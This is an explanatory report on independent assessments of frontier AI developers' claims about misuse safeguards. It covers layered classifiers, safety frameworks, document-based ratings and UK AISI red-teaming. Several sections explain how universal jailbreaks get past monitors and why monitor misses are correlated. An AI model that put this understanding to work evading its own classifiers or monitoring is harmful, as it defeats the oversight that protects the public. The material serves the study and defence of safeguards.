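# Independent assessments of frontier AI developers' claims that their misuse safeguards are adequate

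## What developers mean when they say misuse safeguards are adequate

Misuse safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes to stop people from using its models for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. People use them through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. In both cases the developer runs the model on computers it controls, so it can refuse requests, check answers and close accounts. The developer usually publishes a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. Since 2025 many system cards have contained an adequacy claim, which is a statement that the misuse safeguards reduce some risk enough to release the model.

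Some outsiders assess these claims by rating the published documents, while others test the models themselves. The testers include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as well as red teams, which developers hire to attack a system and find its weaknesses. Other people attack the models uninvited once they are public. Most of these testers look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Developers make different claims about their safeguards, so a jailbreak that refutes one developer's claim may not refute another's.

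### The layers of safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, covers three models: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as "High" capability in two areas. In biology and chemistry, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. In cybersecurity, it means a model removes bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working at scale. OpenAI released the models and justifies the release by citing several layers of safeguards.

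Misuse safeguards start with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In cybersecurity, the model may teach, debug, and help a person look for vulnerabilities in code, but it should not help develop advanced malware or run long automated campaigns against other people's live systems. A model can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly worse than the 95.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It avoided refusing harmless biology questions 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, with no other safeguards switched on, so other safeguards would have to stop the unsafe responses to roughly one in eighteen severe requests.

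The other safeguards are mostly classifiers, separate automated systems that check requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and can block an answer. In Sol and Terra, an activation classifier monitors the model's internal numerical activity as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while another check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or ends it. On all three models, a fast classifier also sorts conversations by topic. It sends anything that touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to match each response to a list of threats and block those above its policy line. OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the two, hoping that a prompt that defeats one will not automatically defeat the other.

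Classifiers of this strength cover only some topics. Testers call a request in-scope if the developer's strongest safeguards are meant to block it. Answering a rude or mildly dubious question outside that scope is not a failure of those safeguards, though headlines about jailbreaks often blur the difference.

Monitoring accounts across conversations can reveal patterns that no single message would. When an account crosses a risk threshold, for example by repeatedly trying to chain software exploits, OpenAI may review it more deeply, automatically and in some cases manually. It can then add monitoring, tighten blocking, cut off access to sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. Companies that build products on the API can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without shutting down the whole product.

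Finally, OpenAI has a trusted access programme, which gives vetted security professionals and life-science organisations help that it withholds from everyone else. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous categories of request. Although the programme loosens restrictions for some, it works as a safeguard because it lets OpenAI set stricter defaults for the general public without denying help to defenders who need it.

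Other developers layer their defences similarly. Anthropic's plan, written in October 2024 and kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), also has four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, and a rapid-response procedure for jailbreaks discovered later. OpenAI also reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again, but describes this as part of its testing rather than as a separate layer.

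### The change of argument in 2025

Until the spring of 2025, developers' arguments that their models were safe to release did not depend much on safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes two ways to make such an argument. A developer can show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe even if it has them. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below a threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. OpenAI and Google were still arguing that models such as o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities.

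Then, within about three months, four of the developers changed their position. According to AI Lab Watch, each said that its model might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons, and that its safeguards would prevent this. Anthropic did so first, with Claude Opus 4 in May, followed by OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July and announced in August that the model had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards. The evidence for these claims varied a good deal. xAI said that it had deployed "filters", without explaining what they were, and that even without them Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% under a jailbreak.

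On a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions, 36 human experts averaged 22.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%. A developer with results like these can still argue that book knowledge is not laboratory skill, but it can hardly make the older argument that its model provides no useful information.

Developers still make the capability argument, but about a higher level of capability. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity but not "Critical", the top level of its scale, because the model could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A month later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model Astra. A developer that relies on safeguards instead has to delay release if it doubts them. In November, Anthropic paused general release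 of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The standards in the safety frameworks

Each developer defines how good its safeguards must be in its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including xAI. The three policies that follow set standards that sound alike but commit the companies to different things.

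The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, rules out deploying very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". OpenAI repeats the phrase when it claims that GPT-5.6's safeguards are adequate. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document, published in May, on its legal duties in California and the European Union. By August it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

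Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that individuals and relatively small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic's own plan is more concrete and more modest. It plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation it deployed, and to use access controls, red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report a working jailbreak). It expects to meet the industry standard for known chemical and biological weapons but doesn't guarantee it. The policy's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, so the table provides no standard for judging Anthropic's claims about cyber safeguards.

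Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, counts safeguards as adequate when the evidence suggests that the added likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level". When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

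None of these standards contains a number. After OpenAI adopted its current wording, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that it was very unclear "what level of assurance would suffice". Anthropic's original policy was more specific. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that it tied each capability level to a set of required measures and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. The rewrite of February 2026 replaced much of that with the strong-argument standard. Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason, since the least careful developers set the pace if one careful developer stops while the others carry on. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the result as a plan rather than a commitment, which ultimately depends on trust in the company. That description seems right for all three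 frameworks, since each developer both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

### Four forms of adequacy claim

When developers defend a particular release, they go beyond calling its safeguards "sufficient" or "acceptable" and tend to make one of four kinds of claim. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* contains all four: no tester had found a universal jailbreak, such jailbreaks would be very expensive to produce, the layers worked together as defence in depth, and the remaining risk was comparable to that of models already in use. These claims need to be considered separately because a finding that refutes one may not affect the others.

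The claim that **no universal jailbreak has been found so far** stops being true once someone finds a single universal jailbreak, but finding a narrow one doesn't affect it. People disagree about which jailbreaks are universal, because there is no agreed number of requests that one must unlock. OpenAI asked four private red teams to get prohibited output on multiple examples, graded against a rubric, and treated success at that as a first pass. It then tried the attacks on longer benchmark tasks, because it most wanted to block attacks that survive many steps. Others could reasonably set a lower or higher threshold. The claim also tells readers little unless they know the searchers' hours, skills and access, because two people who looked for an afternoon and fifty specialists who looked for a month can truthfully report the same thing.

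**Jailbreaks are hard to find.** OpenAI concedes in the GPT-5.6 card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, but claims that finding one would take considerable time and effort. This claim can be tested by measuring how much time and effort a discovery takes, though different measurements can suggest different answers. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches, about eighty years of running time for one chip, and reports that it blocked the best universal jailbreak it found. UK AISI, however, often developed universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain within hours. The institute had grey-box access, which means it could see some of the safeguard's internals that ordinary users can't, including the exact policy wording, the safety reasoner's chain of thought and live classifier verdicts. Its times therefore can't be assumed to apply to a criminal without that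 access, and OpenAI doesn't estimate the difference.

Even if a jailbreak takes a lot of time and money to find, once somebody posts it, others need almost none to use it until the developer fixes the flaw. The time and money needed also depend on who the attacker is. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic acknowledges that it may have to hold off attackers more sophisticated than its bug bounties and other current tests can simulate. It set a goal of developing an internal method that finds as many jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers as all its bounty hunters combined, and reported reaching that goal in October 2026.

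**The layers together reduce the risk enough.** This is the claim that the frameworks require, and it is the hardest to refute. A jailbreak alone does not refute it, because the attacker might still lose the account, be blocked again after a repair, or lack a laboratory. OpenAI could therefore, without contradiction, report UK AISI's jailbreak in the same card in which it called the safeguards sufficient. To refute the claim, a tester would have to show that someone could get past the refusals and classifiers, unnoticed by account monitoring, through enough steps to make severe harm significantly more likely.

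Hardly anyone can show that a developer's claim of adequate safeguards is false. A red team working by arrangement with the developer presumably need not fear a ban, so its success reveals little about whether account monitoring would have caught someone without that arrangement. No responsible tester will complete a weapons project to prove that the safeguards fail. Some of the evidence is also confidential, because the public model card only summarises an internal safeguards report. Even after a complete demonstration, the developer could still say that its safeguards reduce risk enough, because it decides what counts as enough. The best evidence against the claim would be a catastrophe, or a near miss, in which the model's help was on record. Years without one would be weak evidence for the claim, because such events are rare anyway.

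A developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate can still be true and meaningful, and the evidence for it can be strong or weak. A universal jailbreak that leaves the model's skills intact seriously weakens the case for the claim, but outsiders usually can't disprove it outright.

**The remaining risk is no greater than that of models already on the market.** Assessors can test this claim by giving publicly available rival models the same task the jailbroken model performed. The claim fails if the new model supplies something the others cannot. Google DeepMind includes this comparison in its standard, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few mitigations. Anthropic calls the approach marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly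 approve the risk report. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

A developer's claim to add little risk can be true while the total risk is high, which is why Anthropic promises in the same policy to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next developer, so small additions can add up even if every developer's claim is true. The claim is harder to support when a developer advertises its new model as the strongest yet, because the safeguards then have to prevent misuse of whatever the model can do that its rivals can't.

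### What a monitor that catches 80.6% is worth

Reported detection rates help show why developers rely so heavily on layered safeguards and why testers look for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity monitor, which combines a topic classifier and a safety reasoner, had a recall of 80.6%, meaning it flagged that share of the high-risk examples in a test set. OpenAI made the set hard on purpose, using borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators particularly wanted to catch, and synthetic examples. For biology, the recall was 94.8%.

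If the monitor has an 80.6% chance of stopping any one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks all five of someone's attempts is 0.806⁵, or about 34%. At least one attempt gets through about 66% of the time. This would be a bad monitor if a single answer were enough to cause a disaster.

Suppose instead that the harm takes twenty steps, that the monitor has the same chance of catching each one, and that one block ends the project. The chance that all twenty get through is 0.194²⁰, or about 6 in 10¹⁵, which is negligible. OpenAI uses the same reasoning in its threat model. It says that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially. OpenAI is also less worried about a single biology response getting past one layer of safeguards, because an attacker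 would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting.

With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent. The jailbreak that gets an attacker past the monitor at the first step also works at the twentieth, so the chance of completing twenty steps is close to the chance of completing one. Even if only one attacker in a thousand holds a universal jailbreak that always works, the chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes all twenty steps is about one in a thousand, more than a hundred billion times the earlier figure. That chance is almost the same whether the monitor's recall is 80% or 95%.

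OpenAI's own experiment suggests that misses are not independent. It took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and ran it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can involve hundreds of interactions with software tools. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model still solved 10.0%. If each miss had been independent, with a probability of 19.4%, that figure would have been effectively zero. The comparison is loose, because many of the steps were probably too innocuous for any monitor to flag. After further fixes, the success rate of this particular attack fell to 0%.

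The two checks behind the 80.6% figure may also tend to miss the same cases. OpenAI lists a recall of 74.9% for cybersecurity prompts and 79.8% for the model's generated text. OpenAI does not spell out how the overall figure combines them, but the natural reading is that a case counts as caught when either check flags it. On that reading, independent checks with these recall rates should have caught about 95% of cases between them. The actual checks caught 80.6%, barely more than the better one alone.

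The twenty-step figure is suspect for other reasons too, mainly because it depends on the assumption that one block ends the project. An attacker who can try again needs on average about five attempts per step, or 103 for all twenty. That total grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. The monitor would block about 83 of those attempts, which would be a strong signal if anyone acted on it. The exponential protection therefore depends less on the monitor than on account monitoring and on how quickly a banned user can return under another name.

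The 80.6% figure is also not the chance of stopping a given attempt. Recall may well be higher on everyday misuse than on a set built to be difficult, and it may be much lower against an attacker who studies the monitor and adapts. The calculation leaves out refusal training, which would stop some attempts before the monitor was needed. It also treats all steps as equally suspicious and equally dependent on the model. An attacker with some skill may need the guarded model for only three of the twenty steps. Even if misses are independent and the attacker never retries, the chance that the monitor misses all three is about 0.7%.

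## Ratings based on developers' published documents

The easiest way to check a developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate is to read what it has published in support. This requires no access to the model, and anyone who doubts the result can read the same documents. Three projects have done this systematically. SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, scores developers' safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone, scored what AI companies were doing about safety and included several longer reviews. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card that the Future of Life Institute, a California nonprofit, issues twice a year.

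All three assessments concluded that developers publish too little to establish that their safeguards are adequate. None included attempts to break the safeguards, so the scores don't measure whether the safeguards work.

### How the ratings work

SaferAI assesses only the safety frameworks. It drew its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains the scale, which runs from 0% if a framework omits the matter to 100% for exemplary treatment. Saying that the company "will" do something scores higher than saying that it "may". Two researchers do the initial scoring, two more check it for consistency, and SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score. Companies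 can respond mainly by publishing a better framework. When xAI and Google DeepMind issued new versions partway through one round, SaferAI rescored the affected criteria.

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered system cards and research papers as well as frameworks, and scored companies out of five. *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, a post about that system, reports that every company was far below four, the score that would count as strong. SaferAI later limited its ratings to frameworks because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a system card describes one model at one moment, and because including the other documents would have given an advantage to companies that publish a lot.

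For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies could take to improve safety, grouped them into categories, weighted the actions and categories by importance, and scored companies using public information. The criteria, weights and scores were one person's judgement. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The reviews published alongside it are more useful for assessing misuse safeguards than its percentage scores, because they examine particular safeguards.

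The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3 from system cards, papers, benchmark results and news reports. It also sent each company a 35-question survey to supplement the public record. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about from A to F. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides what matters most. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

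### The overall scores

| Developer | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | F (0.65) |

In July 2025 SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak". Its December study covered twelve developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Some companies have since replaced the frameworks SaferAI scored. For example, it scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

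No company in the index scored above a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

The two ratings are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for its safety-framework domain. The institute's own panel did only the grading. Both ratings place Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks at the top, partly because they rely on the same reading of the same documents.

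Neither overall score is a good measure of misuse safeguards. In SaferAI's scheme, the criterion for evidence that these safeguards are adequate counts for 1.75% of the total. Raising Anthropic's score on that criterion from 25% to 100% would have added 1.3 points to its overall score. Company culture, including whether staff feel free to speak up, counts for 2.5%. In the index, a sixth of the grade is for plans to deal with AI far more capable than today's, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable.

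These are reasonable things to care about, but a reader who wants to know about jailbreaks has to look at the individual criteria.

### Evidence that the safeguards are sufficient

Five of SaferAI's criteria bear directly on adequacy claims. The table gives the December 2025 scores.

| What the framework should contain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
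| A standard, in words, for how good misuse safeguards must be | 50% | 75% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| The same standard as a number | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A precise definition of the safeguards | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Evidence that the safeguards meet the standard | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| A process for outsiders to verify this | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI did best on wording because it treats resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use, and restricting the riskiest capabilities to trusted users as separate aims. Meta did worst because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate" levels without defining "moderate".

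None of the twelve companies scored above 25% for evidence. To get full marks, a company had to set a target in advance, such as the share of jailbreak attempts its safeguards must withstand, and cite experiments showing that the planned measures reach it. The companies instead described how they might collect evidence later. OpenAI listed possible tests of its safeguards without committing to run them. Google DeepMind described an internal process for judging how well its measures work. Anthropic and Meta promised to stress-test their safeguards, but Meta's promise covered only models it was not considering for external release.

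A score of 25% means that a company has not committed in advance to what evidence would be enough. It can run the tests, look at the results, and then decide that they suffice. Companies may still have evidence that the score doesn't reflect. For example, the detection rates and jailbreak tests for GPT-5.6 are in its system card, which SaferAI's method excludes.

xAI and Google DeepMind have also weakened some of their commitments on safeguards. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI may give vetted red teams unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind used to specify that it would update its safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models. Version 3.0 of its framework says it "may" update them if monitoring after release makes that necessary. SaferAI lowered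 both companies' scores on the relevant criteria. It also noted that a company can remove a promise from a document but keep the practice, and that neither company published reasons that would let an outsider tell whether it had done so.

Reviewers for the 2026 index complained that companies rarely give numerical thresholds, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI hasn't defined who has the authority to act on them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already listed measurable thresholds and independent oversight among the basic requirements that companies failed to meet.

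### Four developers' biology safeguards

In August 2025, shortly after four developers had begun to rely on safeguards against biological misuse, AI Lab Watch examined whether the developers' published arguments held up. It reasoned that a developer whose model might help extremists build a biological weapon has to prevent two things: misuse through its own service, and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would let extremists run it without any safeguards.

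AI Lab Watch rated Anthropic highest on preventing misuse through its service, because it had published a reasonable outline of a plan based on classifiers and decent evidence that they were fairly robust. OpenAI had done much the same, a little less convincingly. AI Lab Watch did not think either company had made a complete safety case. It also noted that safeguards that look adequate when switched on don't help if they aren't always on, and for some companies the published material did not show whether they were.

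Google DeepMind also used classifiers but disclosed almost nothing about them in its report. The company did not state whether they blocked harmful outputs or how often they succeeded, so readers could not tell whether they were as good as Anthropic's.

xAI's claims were dubious as well as vague. Despite the refusal rates that the company had reported, Grok 4 did not refuse direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. AI Lab Watch allowed for an innocent explanation, which is that xAI may have deliberately built narrow filters that work well on the few topics they cover. A company that had published the scope of its filters would not have needed the benefit of the doubt.

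The assessments of protection against theft were harsher. AI Lab Watch used a five-level security scale and considered level 3, roughly enough to keep out criminal groups, appropriate for the models of the time.

- Anthropic said that it was protected against organised cybercrime, which would be adequate if true. But it had excluded many insiders from its standard just before it had to meet it.
- OpenAI said that it had sufficiently minimised the risk and gave no substantive details.
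- Google DeepMind claimed level 2, which was credible and too low.
- xAI claimed to be secure against any motivated attacker short of a state, which AI Lab Watch found very implausible.

An adequacy claim that rests on classifiers therefore depends on security that outsiders could assess even less well than the classifiers themselves.

These verdicts date from August 2025 and concern models that the companies have since replaced. The distinction between safeguards that look weak and those that outsiders cannot see is still useful, because the two problems need different remedies. Google DeepMind, for example, could have answered most of the criticism by publishing a few pages.

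### What system cards leave out

Before the companies changed their argument, AI Lab Watch objected that their evaluation reports did not support the claim that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. If the capability tests are poor, or the developer interprets the results too generously, nobody asks whether the safeguards are adequate.

The complaint was mostly that the developers left out explanations. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth, but OpenAI concluded that the model was still below the danger threshold without explaining why. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no human scores for comparison, and did not say what result would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of the tests it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly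 didn't explain what they meant. For cyberattacks, it reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an older model on three simulated networks, two of which the older model had already beaten.

Developers can also underestimate a model's capabilities by testing it badly. Meta reported weak results on some cybersecurity tests. When other researchers repeated them with better methods, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought the model was probably harmless anyway, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

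Sometimes developers published very little to assess. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a preview and published a simplified six-page model card three weeks later. The lawmakers complained that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" and that Google would not confirm whether UK AISI had tested the model. Readers of the card could not tell who had checked the safeguards, let alone what they found.

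### Objections to the scoring

Google DeepMind objected in 2025 that SaferAI's report left out some of the company's safety efforts, Semafor reported. SaferAI does leave some out on purpose. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments. The choice of documents changes the ranking. SaferAI put Meta a point or two ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas Stein-Perlman, who counted research and system cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. On misuse safeguards alone, SaferAI also scored Google DeepMind higher, with 40% to Meta's 25%. SaferAI's overall score rates a company's commitments, and DeepMind is right that a low one shouldn't be read as a judgement of everything the company does.

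Ratings can also be too high, because a company may not do what its documents promise. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. SaferAI concedes that, without independent audits, it can't tell which promises companies have kept. The Future of Life Institute has the same problem and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Another objection is that the standard is unfairly high, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods and frontier AI companies have had a few years. SaferAI replies that a company which copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is a good answer for governance, where a company could quickly set up a risk committee by imitating a competitor. But it is weak for misuse safeguards, where companies have no good example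 to copy because none scores above 25% for evidence that its safeguards are adequate.

A numerical threshold would also probably help less than SaferAI's criteria imply. SaferAI gives a jailbreak success rate below 1% as one example of a measurable standard. xAI reported a rate of 1% for Grok 4 under a jailbreak, but this reassured almost nobody because a success rate depends on which attacks the tester tries. A useful standard would also have to specify the attackers' skill, time and access, which would make it harder to write and score.

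SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and gives written reasons so that they can dispute its scores. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came third of the twelve. The index gives readers less information, showing averages and selected remarks but not how far the reviewers disagreed. A commenter on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a new version of Stein-Perlman's scorecard, defended numbers as a way to find where companies differ most in what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

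The sharpest dispute is over commitments to pause, which the 2026 index criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". In Anthropic's defence, GovAI pointed out that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards when it dropped the pause, and that it added regular risk reports. The criticism and the defence can both be right, because the change did not weaken Anthropic's classifiers but did remove a public assurance about what the company would do if they became inadequate for a future model.

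Published documents don't reveal whether a safeguard holds under attack, and better scoring can't fix that. If two developers published the same framework and one had a much worse classifier, SaferAI would give them the same score. The score wouldn't change if someone found a universal jailbreak. The AI Safety Index does include some test results, such as benchmarks of how well models resist misuse, but its reviewers regarded passing them as "basic functionality". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned business readers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

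### The index on outside testing

Someone has to attack safeguards to find out whether they hold, preferably someone the developer doesn't control. The index's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, with OpenAI slightly ahead because it worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-.

No company, not even the leaders, had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index assessed. In such a trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, which is the most direct way to measure how much a model would help an attacker. Almost no company let independent experts review its safety evaluations. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished their tests only after a period of broad internal use.

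The reviewers also worried that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. The other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish. The institute had criticised Google DeepMind for paying testers in December 2025, and Euronews (2025) reported the company's reply that its approach was "rigorous" and "science-led", which doesn't address the point about payment. But skilled red-teaming takes weeks of specialists' time, and somebody has to pay for it. A paid tester who may publish anything is probably more informative than an unpaid one who needs the developer's approval to publish.

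One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. All twelve companies scored 0% on it.

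## Safeguard tests by government institutes

UK AISI tests safeguards by attacking them. The institute, which the British government founded in November 2023, had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025. Developers take part voluntarily and often give the testers access that customers don't have.

Only some of UK AISI's tests concern misuse safeguards. In these, the testers leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. Other tests measure what a model can do, and may use a version whose safeguards the developer has switched off. Headlines can make it hard to tell which kind of test took place. If the institute gets a model without safeguards to break into a simulated company network, the result shows what the model can do, but not whether an ordinary user could get the same help.

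### How UK AISI attacks a safeguard

The testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's own policy forbids. They look for a universal jailbreak, because an attacker who has one can use it at every step of a long project. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI calls a universal jailbreak strong if the forbidden answers it gets are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Accuracy matters because an attack that gets a model to answer can also make its answers worse, and a model that has become bad at biology isn't much use to someone who wants a weapon.

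The testers usually know a good deal about the system they are attacking. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company provided for tests of its biological safeguards that year. UK AISI got non-public prototypes of safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, the internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts and switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could probe one component at a time.

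This access speeds up the search for jailbreaks. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning learns why an attempt failed, while an ordinary user sees only a refusal. A model without guardrails presumably helps too, since testers can compare its answers with those they get through a jailbreak.

UK AISI tests safeguards in rounds. It reports its findings, the developer changes the safeguards, and the testers attack again. In 2025 the UK AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the results. Unlike a single test, repeated rounds show whether a repair fixes a general weakness or only stops the attack that the testers reported.

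UK AISI measures how many hours of expert work it takes to find a universal jailbreak. A pass or fail result would not distinguish between systems, because the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The hours are also direct evidence about the developers' claim that jailbreaks are hard to find. But the measure is rough, because it excludes the years the testers have spent learning to do this and the number of failed attempts that would have drawn attention to a real attacker's account.

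### From ten minutes to seven hours

Early safeguards were very weak. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes the institute's tests from May 2024 on four leading models, which it did not name. The institute used one public set of harmful questions and one of its own. When the researchers tried the same simple attack patterns five times in a row, the models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases.

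By December 2025, some models took much longer to jailbreak. UK AISI used requests about biological misuse to compare two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other, roughly a fortyfold difference. The institute credits additional layers of defence, including better refusal training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

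This is real progress, but the fortyfold figure is easy to overinterpret. It compares two systems, and UK AISI doesn't identify them or say whether they came from the same developer. The two times also measure somewhat different work. The ten-minute attack involved finding and applying a weakness that was already public, whereas the seven-hour one required the tester to develop a new attack. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fixing known weaknesses, which is well worth doing but helps only until someone publishes a new attack.

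UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, which is relevant because novices are a major concern for developers. The institute also cautions that getting a model to answer doesn't show how dangerous the answer is. The information might be wrong, or a novice might not be able to use it.

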